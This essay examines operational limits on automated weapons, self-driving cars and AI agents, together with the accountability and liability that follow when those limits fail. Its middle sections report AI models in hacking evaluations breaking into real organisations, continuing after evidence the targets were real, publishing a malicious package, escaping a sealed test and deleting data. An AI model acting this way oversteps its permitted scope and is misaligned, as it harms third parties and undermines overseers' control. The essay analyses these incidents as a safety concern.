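Patriot's designers had also assumed very different surroundings. The Defense Science Board found that the system's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, however, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, compared with nine engagements of enemy missiles. If each of the roughly 60 Patriot units had observed every flight once, there would have been nearly 2.5 million opportunities for a mistake, and an error rate of one in a million would have produced two or three mistakes. The real number of observations is unknown,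 but the calculation shows how a very reliable system can still shoot down friendly aircraft when nearly everything in the sky is friendly.

In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) traces the mismatch back further. John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, began working with Patriot in the late 1970s. One of the manufacturer's engineers told him that the automatic mode's software came from Safeguard, an earlier system meant to destroy nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where it is much easier to mistake one object for another. Hawley calls its software "brittle", meaning it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. When the army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised against using the automatic mode. That changed after the mode seemed to work well against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War.

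The army had the information it needed to expect an error of this kind, although critics of limits are right that the people in charge did not expect a Tornado to look like a missile. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, reports that a series of operational tests had already shown Patriot misclassifying objects in the air. Software upgrades did not fully fix the problem, and crew training did not include the warnings. The Defense Science Board also noted that the identification devices had performed poorly in many exercises.

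### A safeguard that one order removed

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders added a limit. Patriot batteries could stay in automatic mode, but their launchers had to remain on standby, so that the system could not fire until someone had taken a second look.

The limit worked until an officer accidentally lifted it. Hawley describes how radar interference produced a false track that the system reported as a ballistic missile. The officer directing several batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready. He meant only to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired and destroyed a US Navy F/A-18.

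Standby was a hard limit, but it failed because it was the only thing preventing a launch, and the officer who removed it expected another decision before launch. Two of the 11 engagements by American Patriot units in the war hit friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board recommended protected corridors for returning aircraft, which are a limit on area, but it also wanted operators to have more control over what the system did.

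### Weapons that travel further and stay longer

A Patriot battery stays in one place, but loitering munitions move, and newer models fly further and for longer. Bode and Watts argue that this makes it harder to predict where and when a munition will strike, and whom it will hit.

An unconfined munition that flies at 100 kilometres an hour for one hour can reach any point in an area of about 31,000 square kilometres. Halving the flight time cuts that area to a quarter, about 7,900 square kilometres. A time limit therefore helps more with a moving weapon than with a fixed one, but longer flight times also add more places for the user to consider.

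Bode and Watts examined the use of loitering munitions in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine. They recommend limits on duration, area and surroundings, including a ban on using these weapons autonomously in populated areas. They consider such limits necessary but not a replacement for human judgement during an attack, so they also want people to assess each targeting decision directly and in real time. They would ban unpredictable AI, such as machine learning, from the targeting functions.

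Bode and Watts document a trend in design and use, not a rate of accidents. Their evidence comes from public sources, and most manufacturers advertise their munitions as requiring human approval for each strike. Bode and Watts acknowledge that such sources reveal little about how much control operators actually exercise, and urge states to publish more. Nobody outside the armed forces can say how often a loitering munition has struck something its operator did not foresee.

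### The conditions an automated car is built for

Automated road vehicles provide far more data, because they cover hundreds of millions of miles among ordinary people and regulators require companies to report crashes. SAE International, which sets standards for the car industry, defines a vehicle's operational design domain as the conditions under which its automated system is specifically designed to function. These can include the area, weather, time of day and type of road. For example, a domain might cover the mapped streets of one city in any weather except snow.

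Some companies enforce the domain as a hard limit. Waymo's driverless taxis do not take trips beyond their service area, although the company keeps enlarging it. Makers of driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot, which steer and brake while a person remains responsible for driving, have often treated the domain as advice. The manual said where to use the system, but the car let the driver switch it on elsewhere.

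The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, found in two fatal crashes in Florida that drivers could use Tesla's Autopilot on roads it was not designed for. In Williston in 2016 and Delray Beach in 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a lorry crossing the road. Tesla intended the system for highways without cross traffic, but both roads had cross traffic. After the Williston crash, the NTSB asked carmakers to restrict such systems to the conditions they had designed them for. After the second, it named Tesla's failure to do so as a contributing cause, along with the driver's inattention. Tesla had argued that such limits do not apply to driver assistance, because the driver decides where to use it.

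The US road-safety regulator reached a similar conclusion in 2024, after reviewing 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. It identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse appeared to play a role. Tesla had recalled more than two million cars a few months earlier to add stronger warnings and checks.

Staying inside the domain does not prevent every surprise. In Mountain View, California, in 2018, a Tesla on Autopilot steered out of its lane on a divided highway, the type of road the system was meant for, and hit a concrete barrier, killing the driver. The same year, in Arizona, an Uber test car killed a woman wheeling a bicycle across the road. The NTSB found that Uber's software made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

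A crash in San Francisco in October 2023 fits the critics' argument better than the earlier case of a pedestrian crossing the road, which anyone could have foreseen. A human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by the company Cruise. The taxi struck her and stopped. Its software then misidentified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is sensible after most collisions, and it would have been hard to anticipate the case in which it was dangerous.

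Surroundings also change while vehicles are on the road. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars could treat a junction without working lights as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked remote staff to confirm, and requests arrived faster than staff could answer. Cars stopped in the road, and Waymo suspended its service. A geographical limit could not help, because the cars were driving in the same area as the day before. Stopping was still much safer than driving on without an answer.

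### What the crash figures can show

Researchers at Waymo found that the company's first 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, had 85 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human driving in the same cities. Waymo later reported a reduction of about 91 percent over 127 million miles, up to September 2025. Tesla reported one crash for every 6.4 million miles driven with Autopilot in the third quarter of 2025, compared with a national average of one for about every 700,000 miles.

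These figures suggest that both arrangements are safer than ordinary driving, but they cannot be compared with each other:

- **Roads:** Drivers use Autopilot mostly on highways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets. Tesla's comparison is with all roads, whereas Waymo's adjusts for location.
- **People:** A Tesla driver can take over when Autopilot makes a mistake, so the figure measures the person and the software together. A driver may also take over just when driving becomes difficult.
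- **Vehicles:** Waymo's cars have different sensors and professional maintenance. Teslas are newer than the average American car.
- **Counting:** The companies define a crash differently, and each has a commercial interest in its own figures.

Since 2021 the US regulator has collected crash reports on both kinds of system, but it does not require companies to report the miles driven with the system on. The reports alone therefore don't provide crash rates.

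Even perfect figures for these two companies would not isolate the effect of a hard limit, because so much else differs between them. A better test would compare the same driver-assistance system on the roads it is meant for and on other roads, with similar traffic and drivers. Waymo can't provide this comparison, since its cars carry no passengers outside their domain. The NTSB's narrower but more direct findings show that advice failed to keep two drivers within the domain, and that a technical restriction would have prevented Autopilot from operating where they crashed.

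### When a sealed test was open to the internet

AI companies test their models' hacking skills by giving a model a fictional target and hidden information to find. Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* in September 2026, after discovering that its models had broken into real organisations' systems during four such tests. The tests relied for safety on a limit on where the models could act. The models were allowed to attack anything they found because everything they could reach was supposed to be part of the simulation.

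Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a misconfiguration had left the test machines connected to the internet, and that neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that built the tests, knew about it. The instructions did not say which systems were off limits either, so no limit was in place. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence.

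Each prompt made things worse by stating that the model had no internet access. A model that believed this had reason to conclude that a real company's website was fake. In one exercise, the fictional company had the same name as a real one, and the model attacked the real one. This resembles a weapon striking a civilian lorry that matches its target profile, except that the model recognised that the company was real and assumed it was part of the exercise.

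In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models. By September it had concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way and behaved recklessly. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. When researchers reran parts of the session with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model mostly continued and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model identified its target as real and stopped, but in most reruns it continued.

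Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended. That is good evidence for limits, because someone could have prevented the harm by checking the connection, without predicting which websites a model might find. Critics can answer that nobody had listed an open connection as a possible failure. Anthropic had also never tested how its models would behave in an exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no solution within its intended boundaries.

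Anthropic now asks its testing partners to verify before every evaluation that the test environment is isolated, and to state what is in and out of scope. It also asks them to write boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims that the model has no access. This small change is sensible because the instruction still applies if the connection turns out to be open, whereas the claim would be false and mislead the model. Partners should also confirm that each exercise has a solution, because an agent that cannot complete its task as intended often looks for another way.

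Instructions remain a soft limit, which a model can break. Anthropic built a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the stated scope. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30 percent. Properly configured isolation can also fail. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a sealed test through a previously unknown flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

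### Can limits make the open internet foreseeable?

Some tasks need the internet, so the agent can't be sealed off from it. In late July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave agents internet access in a hacking exercise. According to Out-Law News, AISI did not explicitly tell the agents what they were prohibited from doing online. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, which occurred in 10 of the 122 runs.

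AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the activity had begun three days earlier, according to the technical paper that Willison (2026) quotes. The paper also reports that the attempts failed and that AISI knows of no real-world harm.

No list of hazards could cover everything an agent might find on the open internet, which changes constantly and includes text written to mislead agents. Restricting the agent to an allow-list of ten websites makes its surroundings much more predictable, but then it is no longer using the open internet. Even without knowing which pages the agent will read, a company can limit the consequences by withholding passwords and payment details, capping spending, blocking the agent from publishing anything, and ending the session after an hour.

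These limits protect the agent's owner better than they protect strangers. The owner can calculate the most it could lose from a $100 budget or a copy of one database, but not the harm from uploading a single package, which depends on who installs it. Claude Mythos 5's package was online for only about an hour before the repository's security system removed it. A limit of one upload would still have allowed the upload, so the company would have had to prohibit publishing or have a person approve each package.

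For agents that need internet access during hacking tests, Anthropic plans to work out with its partners whether they can reliably detect and stop runs that go out of scope. Such supervision by software and people seems the right response when nobody can fully foresee the system's surroundings but a quick stop can prevent most of the harm.

Limiting the consequences is not enough for weapons, because an army cannot accept a wrong strike the way a company can accept losing $100. A weapon that may hit people therefore has to be used in surroundings that its user can foresee. If no practical limit can ensure this, that is a reason not to use the weapon there.

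### Evidence that would help to settle the dispute

The most useful evidence would compare the rates of serious incidents inside and outside declared limits, for the same system doing the same work. The incidents of 2026 provide two rates, but not this comparison. Anthropic's first review found six runs with unauthorised access among 141,006 in which the model could have obtained internet access, or about one in 23,500. AISI found unsanctioned action in one run in 12. The second rate is far higher, but Anthropic counted only successful intrusions, while AISI counted failed attempts too, and the models and tasks differed. Many of Anthropic's runs may also never have had a working connection, and its first search missed some runs that did, including the one that led to the fourth incident.

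A company could run a much better experiment by giving the same agent the same tasks under loose, medium and tight limits in a sealed copy of its own systems. It would first list every hazard it expected, then check which incidents had causes on the list.

| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Serious incidents fall steadily as limits tighten | Tight limits do make surroundings more foreseeable |
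| Incidents fall, but most of those that remain have causes nobody listed | Limits reduce harm, but people must still be able to notice and stop the rest |
| Incidents stay about as common under tight limits | The system misreads even simple surroundings |
| Most incidents involve a limit that was not in force | Checking limits matters more than tightening them |

Showing that a failure is rare takes a great many trials. To show with 95 percent confidence that something goes wrong less than once in 10,000 runs, a tester needs about 30,000 runs without a single failure. This is feasible for software but takes years for cars. Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for each road death, so a company would need about 250 million miles without a death to show that its cars do better.

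Armies cannot collect that much evidence from combat, and should not try to. But they can run exercises in which friendly aircraft fly past an air-defence battery, with realistic air traffic and some identification devices switched off, and count how often the battery classifies the aircraft as missiles. Patriot's testers had found such errors before 2003. If armies published the error rates and the conditions of each test, outsiders could judge whether a commander's limits matched the surroundings in which the weapon had worked.

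## Whether the person who sets the limits can be held accountable

On one view, a commander who chooses a weapon's search area, sets its timer and launches it has already made the decision and should answer for every strike that follows. By the same reasoning, a manager who gives an AI agent its permissions and starts it should answer for what it does. Critics accept that this identifies someone to hold accountable, but they object that it doesn't show the person did anything wrong, and that punishing people who did nothing wrong is unjust.

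The two sides sometimes mean different things by "accountable". Courts often make people pay for harm they did not intend and could not have prevented. For example, if a delivery driver carelessly hits a cyclist, the employer usually has to pay, even if it trained the driver well. Criminal punishment normally requires a guilty state of mind, so there may be nobody who can be punished for a harm even when it is clear who must pay.

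### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). Traditionally, the operator is responsible for what a machine does in normal use, and the manufacturer is responsible if the machine is defective. Matthias pointed out that both arrangements depend on someone being able to predict and control the machine. A machine that keeps learning while it works ends up following rules that neither the operator nor the manufacturer wrote, so he argued that neither has enough control to be responsible for what it does.

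Robert Sparrow, also a philosopher, applied the problem to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He considered an autonomous weapon that does something that would be a war crime if a soldier did it. Its programmers may have warned the army that it could attack the wrong targets, and the commander who sent it did not choose the target. Punishing the weapon would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow argued that a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths in it, and concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

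These arguments fit some systems better than others. Sparrow was writing about machines that act for reasons of their own, whereas a Harpy matches radar signals by a rule that its user can know. Matthias was concerned with machines that learn during use, and the ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons would rule out most weapons that do so. AI agents are closer to what Matthias described, because nobody wrote the rules by which a language model chooses its next step, even if the model no longer learns.

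One reply is that people can be to blame for a risk without choosing who gets hurt. Someone who drops bricks from a roof onto a busy street is at fault when one hits a passer-by. By the same reasoning, a commander who sends a munition to search over a busy road for ten hours has chosen to endanger the people on it. This argument is convincing for dangers the commander knew or should have known about, but it does not cover other dangers.

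In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept that some deaths may be nobody's fault. They compare weapons with other engineered products, such as bridges, which people accept if failures are rare enough. Someone is still responsible for setting a fair tolerance for failure, building the weapon to meet it and using the weapon as intended. The comparison is weaker for civilians in a weapon's search area, who have no say in the tolerance and get no benefit from the weapon.

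Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens propose in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015) that a high-ranking person should accept responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. A general who had signed such a promise would probably insist on tight limits. But if she had been careful, a court could not convict her of a war crime just because she had volunteered to take the blame.

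### What war crimes law requires

*Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022), a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), says a prosecutor would have to prove that a person carried out or contributed to an attack that seriously violated the law of war, and did so with a particular state of mind. The person must have acted "wilfully" under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977), or "intentionally" under the Rome Statute, which set up the International Criminal Court.

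The table applies both treaties to a commander whose autonomous weapon kills civilians.

| The commander's state of mind | Additional Protocol I | Rome Statute |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted to hit civilians | War crime | War crime |
| Was practically certain it would hit civilians | War crime | War crime |
| Saw the risk and took it without justification (recklessness) | War crime, according to the ICRC and international tribunals | Disputed; many scholars say no |
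| Should have seen the risk but did not (negligence) | Not a war crime | Not a war crime |
| Could not have foreseen it | Not a war crime | Not a war crime |

The dispute over recklessness matters most when a commander sets limits too loosely, because that commander is usually taking a risk rather than aiming at civilians. According to the ICRC's commentary on the Protocol, "wilfully" covers someone who accepts a possible result without being certain of it. The Rome Statute's general rule instead requires awareness that the result "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Some lawyers think a commander who accepted a high probability of an unlawful attack could still be guilty under the Rome Statute. If they are wrong, the same launch could be a war crime under the Protocol but not under the Rome Statute.

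Neither treaty makes it a crime merely to skip the precautions that the law of war requires, although failing to check a target can help prove intent. Some countries punish certain negligent attacks under their own laws or through military discipline. The law is also unsettled on whether a commander commits a war crime by failing to abort an attack that has become unlawful. The states that drafted the Rome Statute could not agree on a general rule about failures to act. This is a serious weakness if limits are to work together with supervision, because supervisors fail mainly by not acting.

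### What commanders must prevent

Commanders can also be guilty of failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes. The standard is lower, because the Rome Statute requires only that a military commander should have known of the crimes. Bo and colleagues report the example of a commander who knows that a software update would make a weapon more accurate but does not install it.

Command responsibility may avoid the problem of intent, but it applies only if a subordinate committed a crime. Some lawyers would treat the weapon as the subordinate. Others reply that a weapon cannot intend anything and so cannot commit a crime. If the soldier operating it had no criminal intent either, there was no crime for the commander to prevent. The second view fits better with the principles that states affirmed in 2019, which include not treating these weapons as if they were human.

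The commander must also have had effective control. Some lawyers think this requires watching the weapon in real time and being able to change its instructions and abort the attack. On that reading, a commander who loses contact with a weapon after launch would be harder to convict under this doctrine than one who kept watching. That would give commanders a bad incentive to lose contact, though they could still be guilty of launching an unlawful attack.

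Engineers are even harder to convict. They may have set the target profile years before the war, and the Rome Statute covers people who assist a crime only if they do so "for the purpose of facilitating" it. A programmer who carelessly wrote a profile that was too broad did not have that purpose.

A state can be responsible even when no individual is guilty. The general rules on state responsibility do not require fault unless the particular obligation requires it. They cover failures to act as well as decisions made while developing a weapon. But accidental harm to civilians is not always a breach of the law of war, so a state does not automatically owe compensation for it.

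### What states and the ICRC have said

Boulanin and Bo (2023), in *Three lessons on the regulation of autonomous weapons systems*, point out that states agree in principle that machines cannot be held accountable but have not settled how to hold people accountable in practice. The December 2025 draft from the CCW talks (GGE on LAWS) goes a little further and makes states, parties to a conflict and individuals responsible "at all times" for their decisions about these weapons. States must ensure individual accountability, including through a responsible chain of command, and must have effective ways to investigate incidents. They should also provide understandable controls, instructions and training.

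The draft doesn't require an army to record what limits a weapon had or who set them. Without that record, an investigator may be unable to tell a commander's bad decision from a fault in the weapon. The draft also isn't binding, and in November 2026 states agreed only to more talks.

The ICRC excludes how to hold people to account from the scope of its 2025 position paper and refers readers to the SIPRI report. It argues that commanders must judge every possible strike in advance, without explaining what should happen to a commander who judges badly.

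Critics doubt that existing law will help victims of autonomous weapons. Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* (2026) argues that victims may have no remedy, because it is unclear who the perpetrator is or how the decision to kill was made. In *Accountability for the Taking of Human Life with LAWS in War*, the ethicist Esther Reed argues for a new mechanism for attributing accountability.

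### Who sets an AI agent's limits

Several companies and people usually set an AI agent's limits, and each can make its own mistakes.

| Who | What they control | Example of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | What the model learns to refuse; often also what users can see and stop | Hiding what sub-agents do from the user |
| Deploying company | Credentials, tools, networks and spending caps | Letting a refund agent make bank transfers |
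| User | The task and any extra instructions | Asking for a cleanup without saying what to keep |

At least four companies were involved in the data loss at PocketOS. The agent was a product of the software company Cursor and ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*. PocketOS had left a powerful token for its cloud provider in an unrelated file, where the agent found it, and the provider let a single call delete the backups too. A tighter limit at any of the four companies could have saved the data, so it might be better to blame whoever could have set one most easily than whoever typed the request.

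A user can be at fault for failing to stop something only if they could see it. *Operational Agency* (2026) applies this to agents that create sub-agents. If the developer's design prevents the user from observing the sub-agents, the developer should not escape liability by arguing that the user failed to step in.

### Liability law in 2025 and 2026

Since 1 January 2026, California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* has barred defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". They can argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that something else caused it or that someone else was partly at fault, so victims still have to prove their case. According to *AB 316*, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill behind the law, labour unions supported the bill and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it.

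The European Union has gone further on compensating victims with its new Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the directive treats software and AI systems as products and makes producers strictly liable for defects, so victims do not have to prove fault. Producers are also liable for defects that arise because a system kept learning after its release. If a producer withholds technical evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, the court presumes that the product was defective.

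However, only individuals can claim under the directive, and it does not cover data used for professional purposes. A European company in PocketOS's position would have to rely on its contracts or on national negligence law to recover the cost of a lost business database.

Courts have also been sceptical of attempts to blame the software or the user. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries, rejecting the defence that users can check the answers themselves (Schneier, 2026, *AI and Liability*). Both cases were about what the software told people, so they are weaker precedents for an agent that deletes files or breaks into a computer.

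It remains unclear who is liable under American law when an AI agent breaks into a company's systems. *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* (Stan, 2026) found no settled answer after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had entered other companies' systems. In October the White House wanted to rely on lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe, according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). But experts doubted that existing law covers rogue agents, and members of Congress were drafting bills. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has refused to treat agents as independent actors.

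### How foreseeable is an agent's mistake?

In most countries, victims who sue for negligence must show that the harm was foreseeable. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that this is difficult with agents, because one prompt may lead to hundreds of decisions that the user did not expect. It adds that this may become easier as the dangers become better known.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that it has already changed. The kind of harm must have been foreseeable, but not exactly how it came about. After so many published cases of agents taking unauthorised and irreversible actions, a company should know that its own agent might do the same. A responsible director therefore could not deploy an agent without limits on its authority and a way to revoke that authority. This seems right for deletions, leaks and overspending, which have all happened repeatedly. The argument also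 means an agent's unpredictability counts against the company that deploys it, because the company knew the agent was unpredictable.

American judges sometimes decide whether someone was negligent by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the amount by which it reduces the probability of harm, and L is the loss. In an invented example, replacing an agent's broad token with a narrow one takes $500 of an engineer's time. It cuts the yearly chance of destroying $2 million of customers' data from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50,000. The expected saving is $1,960 a year, so keeping the broad token would be negligent.

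The narrow token still leaves an expected loss of $40 a year. If any further precaution would cost $5,000, the company is not negligent in leaving it out, and the customers bear the remaining risk. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence law is adequate if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk agents pose to others. Under strict liability, the company would pay for the remaining accidents too. That seems fairer to strangers, since the company profits from the agent and they don't, but being liable would not mean that anyone in the company was to blame.

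### Three cases

The claim that whoever sets the limits should answer for the results is easiest to test on particular cases.

**The harm was foreseeable and inside the limits.** A commander sends a munition to spend ten hours searching a road for a type of army lorry, although she has read a report that fleeing civilians are driving the same model there. The weapon works as intended and kills a family. She is to blame, but whether a court could convict her of a war crime may depend on the dispute over recklessness. In a similar case involving a software agent, a shop's manager gives the refund agent the whole customer list, against a security consultant's advice. An instruction planted in a complaint then leads the agent to send the list to a fraudster. The fraudster is most to blame, but the manager is also at fault for giving the agent the access that made the theft possible.

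**The harm was unforeseeable and inside the limits.** Another commander confines a radar-seeking weapon to an empty stretch of desert for 30 minutes, after thorough tests and checks. That morning, scientists secretly entered the area with an experimental instrument whose signal happens to match an enemy radar's, and the weapon kills them. Under the criminal law that Bo and colleagues describe, nobody is guilty. In the refund version, the agent correctly returns $38 for a broken kettle. The payment raises the customer's savings just above the limit for a state benefit, and she loses a month's benefit. Neither the manager nor the developer did anything wrong.

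**The harm was outside the limits because of a malfunction.** Suppose a munition strikes a village 12 kilometres outside its area because its boundary mechanism failed. The commander is not to blame if she had good reason to trust the mechanism, since weapon users are entitled to assume that earlier testers and engineers did their work in good faith. The blame may lie with a technician who skipped a test. Similarly, suppose an accountant tells an AI agent not to touch the files for March. When the conversation grows long, the agent's software replaces it with a summary that omits this instruction, and the agent deletes the files. The software's maker is at fault if it had not tested for this. The accountant's firm may also be at fault if it protected the files only with an instruction when it could have locked them.

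The table shows who could have to pay in each case, and what evidence would settle the matter.

| Case | Who could have to pay | Record that would prove it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreseeable: lorry | The commander's state | The limits she entered; the report and when she read it; the weapon's manual |
| Foreseeable: customer list | The shop | The permissions, who approved them and when; the consultant's warning |
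| Unforeseeable: scientists | Perhaps nobody, though the state may offer money | Test results; checks of the area; the signal that triggered the strike |
| Unforeseeable: refund | Probably nobody | A log showing the right order, amount and card |
| Malfunction: village | The state, and perhaps the manufacturer | The boundary entered; the weapon's position log; test and maintenance records |
| Malfunction: March files | The firm, which may claim from the software's maker | The original instruction, and what the agent's software kept of it |

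The first case supports the view that the person setting the limits has made the decision. The second supports critics of that view, at least about blame. But such an accident can be unforeseen only once, because afterwards the army knows that such instruments can trigger the weapon. In the third case, written limits help to clear the person who set them and direct attention to whoever should have made sure that they worked.

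### Records that survive the accident

The British government has argued that automatic recording by autonomous weapons might even improve accountability. That is plausible, since soldiers often remember firefights poorly. But a loitering munition is destroyed when it strikes, so it must transmit its log first, and jamming can prevent that. The army should at least keep a copy of the limits at the launcher.

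Armies also control most of the evidence. Outside investigators usually depend on a state's willingness to share it, and Bo and colleagues note criticism that internal inquiries too often dismiss harm to civilians as a regrettable accident. If a weapon recognises targets by machine learning, even an investigator with data showing what its sensors detected and what it attacked may not be able to tell why it attacked.

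Agents' logs are often no better. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test in which the best of three methods found the step responsible for a failure in only 14.2 percent of cases. In another study, logs rarely included people's approvals and never included timestamps. The lost instruction about the March files is also realistic. In one set of tests, software that summarises long conversations kept only 17 percent of users' constraints on average.

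The log of approvals that Shah and Kathrotia propose would also record when each action happened, where the information behind it came from and which user constraints were in force. Ordinary software would write the log, because the model's output may be wrong about what it read or why it acted. The accountant could use the log to prove that she gave the instruction and that the software dropped it.

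### The chief executive's yearly signature

The American market access rule, which Knight Capital broke in 2012, requires a named person to vouch for a broker's limits. The Code of Federal Regulations requires the broker to review its risk controls at least once a year, following written procedures. Its chief executive must then certify that the controls comply with the rule and that the review took place, and the broker must keep the certificate. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the body that oversees American brokers, says that this certification is based on periodic tests of the controls.

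The rule partly answers the objection that naming a person doesn't show that the person is at fault. The chief executive has to confirm that the limits meet a standard and that someone has checked them, both of which she can find out before signing. She does not have to predict every order or promise that none will go wrong. If she signs without a review, or after tests have failed, she is at fault regardless of what the software later does.

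A broker that delegates some of its legal checks to a customer remains responsible for the whole system of controls. A similar rule for AI agents would prevent a company from shifting responsibility to the supplier that configured its agent's permissions.

A chief executive's signature still means little if the review behind it is poor. The rule requires controls "reasonably designed" to manage risk, and people can disagree about what counts as reasonable. Chief executives rely on what their staff tell them, and signing a yearly certificate can become a habit, just as approving permission prompts does. The SEC brought its case over Knight's losses against the company, which paid the fine.

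A yearly signature would be too infrequent for weapons, because the surroundings change with each operation. A commander could sign the limits before each launch, with the test results and the latest information about the area attached. For agents, a named manager could certify the permissions before deployment, and again whenever the company adds a tool or changes the model. The certificate should state that someone has tried to exceed each hard limit and failed, since a list of intended limits would not have revealed the problem at PocketOS.

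### When blame falls on the nearest person

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies technology, warns in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the person closest to an automated system often takes the blame when it fails, even if they had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, she argues, the human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the company behind it.

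In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Federal investigators found that the safety driver had been watching her phone and that Uber had managed its safety risks badly. Prosecutors did not charge the company, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was plainly at fault, but Uber had given her the job of watching a machine that nearly always works, which people do badly.

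Limits set in advance can move blame away from people who only operate the system. If headquarters sets a ten-hour search and a lieutenant only presses the button, a written record shows who made the decision. The British Automated Vehicles Act 2024 similarly makes an "authorised self-driving entity", typically the manufacturer or software developer, responsible for how a car drives itself, and generally protects the person in the driver's seat from prosecution for how it drives in that mode. *Embodied AI* (2025) recommends defining such a role for other robots.

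But written limits can also be used to make someone a scapegoat. Headquarters could make the lieutenant sign the ten-hour limit even though she had no power to change it. A software company could ask users to accept a long list of permissions and later argue that the users had set the limits themselves. An employer could forbid agents from touching live systems, set deadlines that nobody can meet without breaking the rule, and then dismiss whoever breaks it.

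It is fair to hold the lieutenant accountable for the limits she signed only if she knew what the weapon might encounter, had time to consider it, and could have refused or chosen a shorter search. The record should therefore include any limits that people asked for and did not get. If she requested one hour and headquarters insisted on ten, investigators should start with headquarters.

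## Whether limits stay narrow under competition

Critics expect competition to loosen most operating limits. They think armies and companies will set careful limits while these put them at little disadvantage, then widen them once a rival gains by widening its own. For example, a headquarters may order a ten-hour search when its lieutenant asked for one hour because the enemy's munitions already search for ten. Supporters of limits reply that wide limits often hurt the side that uses them, and that binding rules can restrain all rivals at once.

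### The incentive to widen

Suppose two rivals, A and B, each choose between narrow and wide limits. The payoffs below are invented, and higher numbers are better.

| | B keeps narrow limits | B widens |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps narrow limits** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A widens** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

A does better by widening whatever B does. If B stays narrow, A gets 4 instead of 3, and if B widens, A gets 2 instead of 1. B faces the same choice, so both widen and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had stayed narrow. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

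The result changes if wide limits cause losses to the side that uses them. Widening gains A one point whatever B does, so if A also loses more than one point through friendly fire, lost data or lawsuits, it should stay narrow even if B has widened. For example, American commanders restricted their Patriot launchers in 2003 after losing an allied aircraft, for reasons unrelated to the enemy's behaviour. But this protects other people only if someone penalises the user for harming them. Without a penalty, an army may lose nothing by using a wide search area that endangers villagers.

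A binding rule can also change the result if someone verifies that both sides obey it. If inspectors catch a violation with probability q and the penalty is p points, a side loses more than it gains by widening its limits when q × p is greater than 1. A penalty of 4 points is enough if inspectors catch more than a quarter of violations. However, q may be close to zero for a time limit that an operator types in before launch.

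Rivals who meet repeatedly can sometimes manage without inspectors, because each can threaten to widen permanently if the other does. With these payoffs, the threat works if

δⁿ ≥ 1/2

where δ is the chance that the contest continues for another round and n is the number of rounds it takes to notice that the other side has widened. If each side notices after one round, a 50 percent chance of continuing is enough. If noticing takes six rounds, the chance must be at least 89 percent. Secrecy therefore makes narrow limits much harder to sustain.

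### What has widened in Ukraine

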